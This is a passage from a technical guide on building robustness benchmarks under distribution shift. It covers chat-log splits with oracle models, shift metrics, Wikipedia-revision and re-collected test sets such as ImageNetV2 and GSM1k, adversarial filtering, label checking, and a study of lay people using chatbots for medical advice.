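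Both rules make the test set less like real traffic. If a template accounts for 5% of what a chatbot receives, a benchmark that keeps five copies of it will provide little information about performance on that 5%. It is best to apply the strict rules when separating training data from test data, and then report two scores, one that counts every prompt equally and one that counts every user equally.

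### Comparing each model with an oracle

A model may do badly on a new group's prompts because its training data included none from that group, or because the prompts are hard for any model. To separate these explanations, Seegmiller and Preum compared each model with an "oracle", a model with the same design and amount of training data, but trained on the target group's prompts. If Tokyo's prompts are hard for any model, the oracle should do badly on them too.

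They used three base models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. Each learned to imitate the answers that OpenAI's models had given in the log. With 27 training sets, this made 81 models besides the oracles. In every setting, the model and its oracle answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. (How far to trust such a judge is a matter for the section on scoring.)

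The model's loss rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the oracle. Seegmiller and Preum summarize the averages as 44% for time, 88% for user groups and 88% for regions. Their more detailed figures put user groups slightly lower:

| Split | Settings | Model lost | Model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 56 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
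| Region | 72 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

A loss means only that the other answer was better. Both answers may have been good, or both bad, so 88% is not a failure rate. The 73% average over all settings, which the paper describes as a performance drop, is not a failure rate either.

### Measuring the size of a shift

Seegmiller and Preum also compared 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts in each setting to measure how much the prompts themselves differed. They used four measures, each of which can miss a different kind of change.

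**MAUVE** compares how often different kinds of text occur in two collections. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine-written text with human text. The software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and sorts the embeddings into clusters. Let P and Q be the shares of the two collections that fall into each cluster. MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two:

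R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), which is zero if the shares are identical. If stories make up 40% of the old prompts and 10% of the new ones, they make up 25% of an equal mixture. This cluster then adds 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.25) ≈ 0.19 to the old collection's divergence. Changing the mixture weight λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score of 1 means the two collections have the same shares, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

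*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes, so MAUVE can miss differences in features such as spelling. Pillutla and colleagues recommend sampling at least a few thousand texts from each collection, because smaller samples make collections look more alike than they are. They also advise using the scores only to compare one pair of collections with another, since the absolute value depends on the software's settings.

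**The delta-score** measures how typical the new prompts would be in the old collection. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, define the depth of a text x in a collection P as 2 minus its average distance from the texts in P, so a text near the centre has high depth. The delta-score is the probability that a random new prompt Y is at least as deep in the old collection as a random old prompt X:

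Δ(P, Q) = Pr[D(X, P) ≤ D(Y, P)]

The delta-score is the average score of all new prompts, where a prompt that is more central than 30% of the old ones scores 0.3. A value of 0.5 suggests no shift, and lower values mean the new prompts are outliers. But the score depends only on how central the prompts are, not on what they are about. If a shop's customers began asking only about its most typical product, the score would rise above 0.5 even though the mix of questions had changed a lot.

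**Perplexity** measures how badly a model trained on the old prompts predicts the words of the new ones. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A language model's original training covers so much text that it predicts most prompts well, and Seegmiller and Preum suspect that this hides much of the shift. A prompt with low perplexity can also be hard to answer.

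**BLEU**, a measure from machine translation, counts how many sequences of one to four words the two collections share. It detects new vocabulary and phrasing, but it counts a paraphrase as a change even when the meaning is the same. Two collections that share a long template will look similar even if users fill it with very different requests.

These scores mean little without a baseline, because two random samples from the same log also differ. Seegmiller and Preum therefore measured 72 pairs of random samples:

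| Split | MAUVE | Delta-score | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 |

Lower values mean more shift, except for perplexity, where higher values do. A BLEU score of 0.49 for user groups might look like a large difference, but random samples reach only 0.57. On MAUVE the gap is much wider, 0.61 against 0.96. The baseline also exposes the weakness of perplexity, which puts user groups closer together than random samples. (Perplexity as defined above can't be lower than 1, so the paper's figures must be on some other scale.)

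Part of the regional shift is a difference in language. One of the "English" prompts from Paris asks in French for a clear explanation of a pipeline, so the language filter evidently missed some French. A builder who wants to compare regions within one language should have people check the language of a sample of prompts from each region before computing anything.

### What the loss rates can and cannot support

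User groups differ less than time periods on all four measures, but their loss rate is twice as high, so the size of the shift can't explain the difference. This is clearer for California and Tokyo, whose prompts have a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts still lost 77% of the comparisons on California's.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the oracles were trained. For user groups and regions, the oracle trained only on the target's prompts, and the other model trained on none of them. For time, the oracle trained on all months up to and including the target. For example, if a model trained on months 0 to 3 is tested on prompts from month 7, its oracle trained on months 0 to 7. Half of the oracle's training data then comes from the same period as the model's, and only an eighth comes from month 7. Averaged over all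 possible pairs of months, the shared part is also half. The two models are therefore much more alike than in the other splits, which would bring the loss rate closer to an even result however much the prompts had changed.

The result for time is nearly even. The models lost 44% of the comparisons, while two equally good models with the same number of ties would each lose about 41%. Seegmiller and Preum report that losses increase with the gap between training and test, but a longer gap also means that the oracle shares less data with the other model. With only 100 prompts in each comparison, chance alone would make loss rates vary across settings with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is about as much as they varied.

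The time oracles had another advantage because the models learned from the answers in the log as well as the prompts, and the answers changed over time. Zhao and colleagues report that they suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 to save money, but that it handled more conversations than GPT-3.5 from January 2024 onwards. An oracle trained on later months therefore had more answers from GPT-4, the stronger model, to imitate, and a judge might prefer its responses even if users' prompts had not changed.

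Models won almost exclusively on their own group's prompts. That may be because groups differ in what they need from a chatbot. It may also be because the same people, with the same templates, appear in both the oracle's training data and the test. The 88% figures can't be explained by some groups' data making better models overall, because each group's data train the oracle in some settings and the losing model in others.

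The published examples suggest that the second explanation is worth checking. Two of the prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, and two from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed" story. These look like the habits of one or two people rather than of a state. A few people write so much in this log that several thousand English prompts from Tokyo or Krasnodar Krai could also come from a handful of users.

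To check whether the groups really differ, a builder could assign users to eight groups at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the comparison with oracles. Random groups of people should need similar things from a chatbot. If models still lost almost every comparison outside their own group, the benchmark would be measuring differences between individual users and their templates. If losses fell to about 45%, the original groups would really differ. Seegmiller and Preum report a random baseline for the size of the shift but not for the loss rate, and they randomly divide prompts rather than people.

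Even a clean result would apply mainly to small models with narrow training. Seegmiller and Preum trained base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 5,000 or 10,000 examples. A company that adapts a small model to its own customers does something similar, but a large general assistant is trained on many kinds of requests from many kinds of people.

### Testing an assistant that nobody will retrain

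Most people who test a commercial assistant can't train an oracle, and wouldn't learn much from one, because they want to know how the existing assistant will handle new prompts. They can keep the same splits and measures of shift, but should compare the assistant's performance on a reference set of prompts from a period or group it has already served with its performance on a shifted set from a later period or new group. The verifier has to judge each answer against criteria for that prompt, because there is no second answer to compare it with.

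Without an oracle, the builder can instead allow for differences in difficulty between the two sets by testing many assistants on both and calculating effective robustness, as with the image classifiers in the previous section.

The builder should also score each type of task separately. Suppose an assistant passes 90% of coding prompts and 70% of medical ones in both years, but medical prompts rise from 20% to 50% of the total. Its overall score falls from 86% to 80% although it does no worse on either task. Users do get worse answers on average, but the way to fix this is to improve the medical answers, not to make the assistant more tolerant of new wording.

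Margins of error have to account for prompts that come from the same person. If each user contributes m prompts and the results for one user's prompts have a correlation of r, then n prompts give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 prompts from 50 people are equivalent to about 208 independent prompts. At 80% accuracy, this increases the margin of error from 2.5 points to 5.4. Adding prompts from new users therefore reduces the margin more than adding the same number from existing users.

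Prompts from old public logs may already be in a current assistant's training data. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that developers have used WildChat, one such log, both to train models and to build benchmarks. Recent prompts from a private log avoid this problem and resemble current use more closely.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) forecasts how often a new model will behave badly by having it continue real conversations from before its release and measuring the rate of bad behaviour in its replies. With recent ChatGPT conversations, the forecasts differed from the rates after release by an average factor of 1.75. With WildChat the error was larger, but behaviours that were more common in the forecast still tended to be more common in use. An outside tester can therefore use WildChat for a rough estimate of how often an assistant misbehaves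 in chat. OpenAI compared WildChat only with ChatGPT traffic, and says that agents would need a separate check.

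## Building test sets from revised, re-collected and filtered material

Existing benchmarks come with answer keys, whereas a builder using prompts from a chat log has to work out what a good response to each would be. To create a natural shift from an existing benchmark, a builder can replace its texts with revised versions, follow its original instructions to collect new items, or search for real items that a particular model gets wrong. All of these methods can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to robustness, and builders have to spend much of their effort ruling those reasons out.

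### Replacing passages with revised versions

Many question-answering benchmarks show a model a passage from Wikipedia and ask about it. Wikipedia's editors keep changing these passages, and the site stores every version. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used this history to build shifted versions of nine benchmarks:

1. Download the full revision history of each article in the benchmark, remove the markup and split the text into paragraphs.
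2. Compare each revision with the one before it. Where an editor modified a paragraph, keep the old and new versions as a pair if both are longer than 500 characters.
3. Look for the benchmark's passages among the old versions. If a passage matches several pairs, pick one at random.
4. Keep the passage only if at least one of its questions still has all its accepted answers somewhere in the new version.
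5. Use the same passages and questions in their original wording as the reference set.

The questions and answers stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the edit or from chance. A company could build the same kind of test from its own help pages. If the returns period on a page changes, the old answer disappears from the text and step 4 removes the question. This keeps most concept shift out of the test.

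The typical error is to keep a question whose answer still appears in the edited passage but is no longer supported by it. Suppose a question asks who designed a bridge and the accepted answer is Maria Lund. An editor corrects the article to say that Lund designed only the towers. A search for the answer still finds her name, so the question stays in the test set, and a model that reads the new text correctly is marked wrong. People have to check yes-no questions by reading the passage, because a search won't normally find the word "yes" in it.

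Wu and colleagues tested 42 models. Small models they trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, lost between 0.2% and 1.5% of their original score, which the paper calls negligible. Larger language models lost more on other benchmarks. Thirteen of them lost an average of 3.9% on a set of yes-no questions (BoolQ), 4.7% on questions that require combining several passages (HotpotQA), and 11% to 12.7% on three sets of questions that people wrote to make a model fail. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as 5%.

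The largest average loss, 22.2%, was on DROP, a set that requires arithmetic and counting. This figure is also the least reliable. DROP doesn't record which article each passage came from, so a language model had to predict the article titles, and individual models' losses ranged from 8% to 43%.

Wu and colleagues also built two harder sets from the edits that had misled the small models. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. Very different models evidently share some of these failures, but the figures overstate the effect of an ordinary edit because the researchers chose edits already known to cause errors.

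To see what made an edit harmful, annotators examined 210 edited passages on which at least one small model had gone from right to wrong, and compared them with passages on which every model stayed right. The kind of edit made no clear difference. Improvements to the prose caused failures, and vandalism sometimes helped. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. Benchmark builders can therefore mark each item by whether the edit changes the answer sentence and report results for the two groups separately.

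People could still find the right answer in 86% of the 210 failures. The other 14% were faulty items, not weaknesses of the models.

Training on edited passages reduced the performance loss. For DeBERTa-large, one of the stronger small models, the loss on one of the harder sets fell from 15.2% to 11.2%. Training on artificial changes also helped, sometimes more than training on edited passages, contrary to what Belinkov and Bisk found in machine translation.

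### Measuring distance from the training text

A model might do worse on an edited passage because it remembers the original. The procedure above can't test this well, since the new version is the next one in the article's history. SQuAD dates from 2016, so some "new" versions may be older than the models and included in their training data.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much each edited passage differed from the text in a model's training data. They tested eight models whose training data is public, using questions from six benchmarks. They kept every matching revision instead of choosing one at random, and dropped the 500-character minimum. For each passage, they found the text of the same article in the model's training data, calculated the similarity between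 the two texts' embeddings, and sorted the passages into ten levels by similarity. They also removed every question the model could answer without the passage.

Accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to the training text, by an average of about 6.6 points for each 0.1 decrease in similarity. The drop varied widely between models and benchmarks, averaging 8.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 2.4 on HotpotQA. In the most extreme case, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 71.1% on the BoolQ passages closest to its training text and 12.5% on the most distant ones.

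Removing the yes-no questions that a model can answer without the passage leaves only those on which its first guess is wrong. A model that ignored the passage and repeated that guess would therefore score 0%, not the 50% expected from random guessing. OLMo 2, which scored 12.5%, may have fallen back on its first guess when the passage was unfamiliar. That is a real weakness, but a different one from failing to understand the text. The score may also rest on very few questions, since 12.5% is one right answer in eight and passages so far from the training text are probably rare.

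Each similarity level contains different passages, so the less similar ones may be harder for other reasons. To check this, Wu and colleagues had people answer an equal number of questions from each level on four of the benchmarks. Human accuracy did not fall consistently as similarity decreased, so the questions on less similar passages were still answerable. A stricter test would ask the same question about several versions of the same passage, which the data should allow because the procedure keeps all the versions.

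### Collecting a test set again

ImageNetV2 served as a natural shift in the comparison of synthetic and natural robustness, but it was built to test whether almost a decade of tuning classifiers on the same ImageNet images had inflated the published scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They searched Flickr with similar queries for photos from the same years, gave crowd workers the original labelling task, and drew 10,000 images from those the workers accepted. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images.

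Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues divide such a gap into three parts. Let S be the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the distributions from which they come:

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The bracket with S and D is the advantage models gain from tuning on the old test images. The bracket with D and D′ is the effect of a difference between the two distributions, and the last bracket is sampling error, at most about 1 point for 10,000 images. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, which is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop, because their developers had more chances to tune. Each point gained on the old ImageNet images came with roughly 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly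 changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

### How noisy selection lowers scores

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to how Recht and colleagues selected images. Both datasets depend on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows the object on its label. To make the new set as clear as the old one, Recht and colleagues estimated each candidate image's selection frequency from about ten workers, then chose images so that the two sets had the same distribution of selection frequencies.

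A share based on ten workers depends partly on luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching coins. Suppose one pile holds only two-headed coins and another holds only fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the two-headed coins with the fair coins that came up heads each time. About one fair coin in a thousand qualifies, but it is still fair. Similarly, most Flickr search results are less clear than ImageNet's images, so a Flickr image with a high share is more likely to have got it by luck than an ImageNet image with the same share.

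A simplified model gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which is shifted upwards, in the original dataset. If n workers judge each image, the new set is a mixture:

new set = n/(n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidate distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set resembles unselected search results. With 40 workers the share falls to 9%, but it never reaches zero.

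Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. Correcting for the difference reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. Another correction method gave 4.6. The slope also fell, from 1.1 to about 1.0. This weakens the argument that tuning played no part, but it doesn't show that tuning did.

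The 3.6 figure is an estimate, because the correction depends on a statistical model of frequencies that can't be observed directly. But the bias is also visible in the original data, where the gap grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the selection with five workers per image instead of ten. The bias distorts effective robustness less than it distorts the plain drop, because the baseline for effective robustness comes from ordinary models tested on the same harder images.

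A builder can avoid most of the problem by using separate judgments to choose items and to check them. For example, if 20 people rate each candidate, the builder can select items with 10 of the ratings and use the other 10 to compare the finished set with the reference set. If the new items are less clear than the reference items on those other 10 ratings, the sets don't match. The same approach applies to any noisy score, including difficulty ratings from a language model.

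### Re-collection as a test of memory

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used re-collection to check whether language models had memorised GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem with that number of steps. Nobody used a language model. A reviewer checked each problem, and another person solved it without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this second check, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8k's, and called the result GSM1k.

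Several checks tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8k and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models from before GSM8k's publication, which could not have memorised it, scored about the same on both sets. This last check takes little work and can be used for any re-collected benchmark, as long as the old models score above chance.

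Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's exact text tended to have larger gaps between the two scores (a Spearman r² of 0.36), which suggests that they had seen some of that text. But one model that lost 6% still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorization does not fully explain these models' ability.

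In a robustness benchmark, a set like GSM1k is most useful as a control. Suppose an assistant scores 90% on a public reference set, 83% on a re-collected version of that set, and 82% on questions from new users. In that case, most of the apparent loss of robustness came from the assistant having memorized the public questions.

### Choosing language datasets that differ enough

Builders can also use existing datasets for the same task as shifted sets. In text, they have often picked these by popularity, and some popular pairs are nearly the same. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced a selection protocol and used it to build BOSS, a suite of five tasks with one reference dataset and three shifted datasets each. The protocol has three requirements:

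- The reference dataset should be large and varied enough to teach a model the task.
- The shifted datasets should come from different sources and have low similarity in meaning.
- Among the candidates from each source, the builder should prefer the one that causes the largest drop in a model trained on the reference dataset.

To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues turned every text into an embedding, averaged the embeddings in each dataset and compared the averages. For sentiment analysis they chose Amazon reviews as the reference dataset, because these cover 29 kinds of product. They then trained a model on them and tested it on all seven candidates:

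| Dataset | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent | Sentences meant to fool models | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% |

The benchmark uses DynaSent, SST and SemEval as test sets. A builder needs more than a similarity score to choose test sets. IMDb is less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is, but the model did better on IMDb than on Amazon itself. One reason is that IMDb and DSC have no neutral reviews, so the model only had to tell positive from negative.

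This also shows the weakness of choosing datasets by the largest drop. A dataset can cause a large drop because its texts are different, because the task is harder, or because its labels are unreliable, and the protocol selects for all three. A builder can separate the first cause from the other two with an oracle trained on the shifted dataset's own examples, as in the study of chat prompts. If the oracle also gets only about half the tweets right, the tweets are hard or badly labelled.

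Some of the shifts in BOSS are artificial. GPT-3 generated two of its datasets, and an automated attack produced another. A benchmark builder who wants to learn about real use should leave such datasets out or report their results separately.

Yuan and colleagues also found that performance on the shifted datasets did not always rise linearly with performance on the reference dataset. In question answering, it rose faster after a turning point. In one case where people had written the shifted items to fool a model, accuracy first fell as models improved on the reference set, then rose. A linear baseline for effective robustness would be wrong in both cases.

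### Keeping only the items that a model fails

Adversarial filtering, the method behind ImageNet-A, keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding pairs that are easy to confuse, and downloaded matching pictures from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
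2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture and removed it if either version got any crop right.
3. They also removed pictures to which either version had given the right class more than 15% confidence.
4. They allowed each particular confusion, such as a lynx mistaken for a Persian cat, at most 15 times.
5. They picked clear, correctly labelled pictures by hand, ending with 7,500.

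The filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and selection by hand left 80. Counts like these are worth publishing with any filtered set, because a score on the final 80 pictures doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general. The earlier counts show that about 11% of the downloaded pictures passed the filter.

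Graduate students recognised about 90% of the objects in ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Even the best model in the study, DeiT-base, which is larger than ResNet-50 and has a different design, scored only 28.2%.

When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet, the curve had a "knee". Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and scores rose steeply for models stronger than ResNet-50. A simple example shows how the filter causes this. Suppose 100 pictures range from easy to hard, and a model of a given ability gets every picture right up to some level of difficulty. The filtering model gets 75 right, so the builder keeps the other 25. A model that can recognise 60 of the original pictures now scores zero, because all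 60 are gone. A model that can recognise 80 gets 5 of the 25, or 20%, and one that can recognise 90 gets 15 of the 25, or 60%. If a is a model's accuracy on all the candidates and f is the filtering model's accuracy, then:

accuracy on the filtered set = (a − f) / (1 − f) if a is greater than f, and 0 otherwise

Above the knee in this example, each extra point of general accuracy adds four points on the filtered set. Real models don't fail in such a neat order, so weaker models still get a few pictures right. The extra confidence conditions and manual selection also make ImageNet-A harder than the formula implies.

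The knee explains why such a set becomes less useful as models improve. Weak models all score about the same on it, and once models pass the filtering model, their scores climb quickly even if they have gained no particular robustness. The knee also complicates the paper's conclusion that better architectures are a more promising way to robustness than data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Hendrycks and colleagues tested augmentation on ResNet-50, where it added about 5 points at best. But ResNet-50 is at the knee, where the filter has removed almost everything that is easy for such a network, while some of the new architectures were already above it.

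Filtering with several models moves or softens the knee, depending on the rule. Suppose three filtering models can recognise 60, 75 and 90 of the same 100 pictures. If the builder keeps only pictures that all three fail, 10 remain and the knee moves up to 90, so the set stays useful for longer but most current models score near zero. If the builder keeps pictures that at least one model fails, 40 remain and the knee moves down to 60. A model that can recognise 75 would score 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, and the set could distinguish a wider range of models. Real filtering models have different weaknesses, so the first rule also removes pictures that only one design fails, while the second keeps them.

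Whichever rule the builder uses, the ranking should leave out the scores of the filtering models, because the selection directly lowered them. Keeping a random sample of the unfiltered candidates also helps, because the builder can then test later models on both sets. If scores rise on the filtered set but not on the random sample, that would suggest the later models have overcome a specific weakness.

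Filtering also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates have the wrong label, and a filtering model is right on 80% of the other 9,900. The filter leaves 1,980 correctly labelled items and all 100 mislabelled ones, since a correct answer to a mislabelled picture counts as a failure. The error rate rises from 1% to 4.8%. If more filtering models then solve three quarters of the remaining correctly labelled items, it reaches 16.8%. Selection by hand therefore has to come after the filter.

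### Checking labels, difficulty and exposure

Wrong labels can imitate a robustness gap in any of these test sets. Suppose a builder has 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, of which 10 have a wrong answer in the key. The builder replaces the passages with revised versions, and the edits make another 40 answers wrong. The shifted set then has 50 bad items. Three models are perfectly robust, meaning that each answers the same share of good items correctly in both sets, and none of them ever happens to match a wrong key:

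| Accuracy on good items | Score on reference set | Score on shifted set | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.4% | 57.0% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 89.1% | 85.5% | 3.6 points |
| 98% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 3.9 points |

All three models appear to lose robustness, and the best appears to lose the most. The quickest way to find the problem is to read the items on which a model went from right to wrong. The 90% model has 36 such items, and all of them have a faulty answer key. The builder should also read a random sample of the other items, because correcting the key only where models failed can raise scores but never lower them, even though some faulty keys will have given credit for wrong answers.

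The human check should use people who have not seen the answer key, and cover both the reference set and the shifted set. In the revision studies, two people answered each question or judged each item, and a third settled disagreements. If people score 90% on a shifted set and 98% on the reference set, an 8-point drop in a model's score may need no further explanation. The people must also suit the task. The students who tested themselves on ImageNet-A belonged to a team that had memorised the list of classes, and other people might have scored lower.

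People may need more time or effort on one test set than on another, so equal human accuracy doesn't prove that the sets are equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues' 15-minute contest is a better measure when nearly everyone can solve the items eventually, but with only 14 people, it could have missed a modest difference.

The builder also has to check whether the test items were in the models' training data. If that data is public, the builder can search it for exact copies. Wu and colleagues found that between 0.2% and 8.7% of their edited passages appeared word for word in the data they could search, depending on the model and benchmark. Such a search misses passages that differ by a single word. For models with secret training data, recent material is the safest choice, as it is with chat prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to publish it later. Because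 testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer, they also held back some extra problems in case the main set leaked.

When a benchmark uses revised texts, the builder should check whether the model saw either the reference set or the shifted set in training. A recently trained model may have seen both the benchmark's old passage and the latest version of the article. To test how a model handles text that has changed since training, the builder should choose edits made after its training data ends, and replace them with later ones when a newer model comes out.

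## Finding failures with several causes in real conversations

A test set of revised passages or prompts from new users can show that a model does worse in changed conditions, but not how a failure develops over several messages. To find failures with several causes, a benchmark builder has to study whole conversations, note which conditions were present when something went wrong, and check which of them contributed to the failure.

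### Medical advice that got lost in conversation

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

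Participants imagined they were the patient, decided what to do and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted health websites. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario and answered the questions themselves, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

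Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the correct answers were lost:

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

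More than a quarter of the correct answers were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the participant. Roughly half of the rest were lost because participants left the condition out of their final answer.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message only partly described the problem. One person with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model gave too much weight to a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

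The second loss arose partly because the models offered several possibilities and participants had to choose among them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant. This favours a model that lists many conditions over a person who lists one. The scoring rule can't explain why the models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation than when tested alone, unless they also listed fewer conditions in conversation.

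Two participants given a scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. The first reply was still dangerous because the other symptoms also called for urgent attention. A benchmark builder should test whether the missing detail caused the different replies instead of attributing them to chance.

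### Exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

A developer would normally try to predict these failures with a medical exam or a simulated patient, and Bean and colleagues tried both. For the exam, they selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20%.

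GPT-4o simulated the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. It received the scenario and instructions to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, which was better than real people did. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

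Differences in simulated patients' scores between scenarios also poorly predicted the differences for people. If the prediction were perfect, a scenario on which simulated patients scored 10 points higher would also be 10 points higher for people, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are well below 1.

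Although one kind of simulated patient failed, others may work, and later sections cover how to build and check them. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or explain their suggestions more clearly. The participants weren't really ill, and with only 30 coded conversations, the share of partial first messages has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The percentages may therefore not apply to current assistants, but the method of measuring success at each stage of a conversation still does.

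### Sampling conversations at random and from reports

Bean and colleagues had an answer key because they wrote the scenarios. Someone building a benchmark from an assistant's log has to find the failures first, and the obvious place to look is users' complaints.

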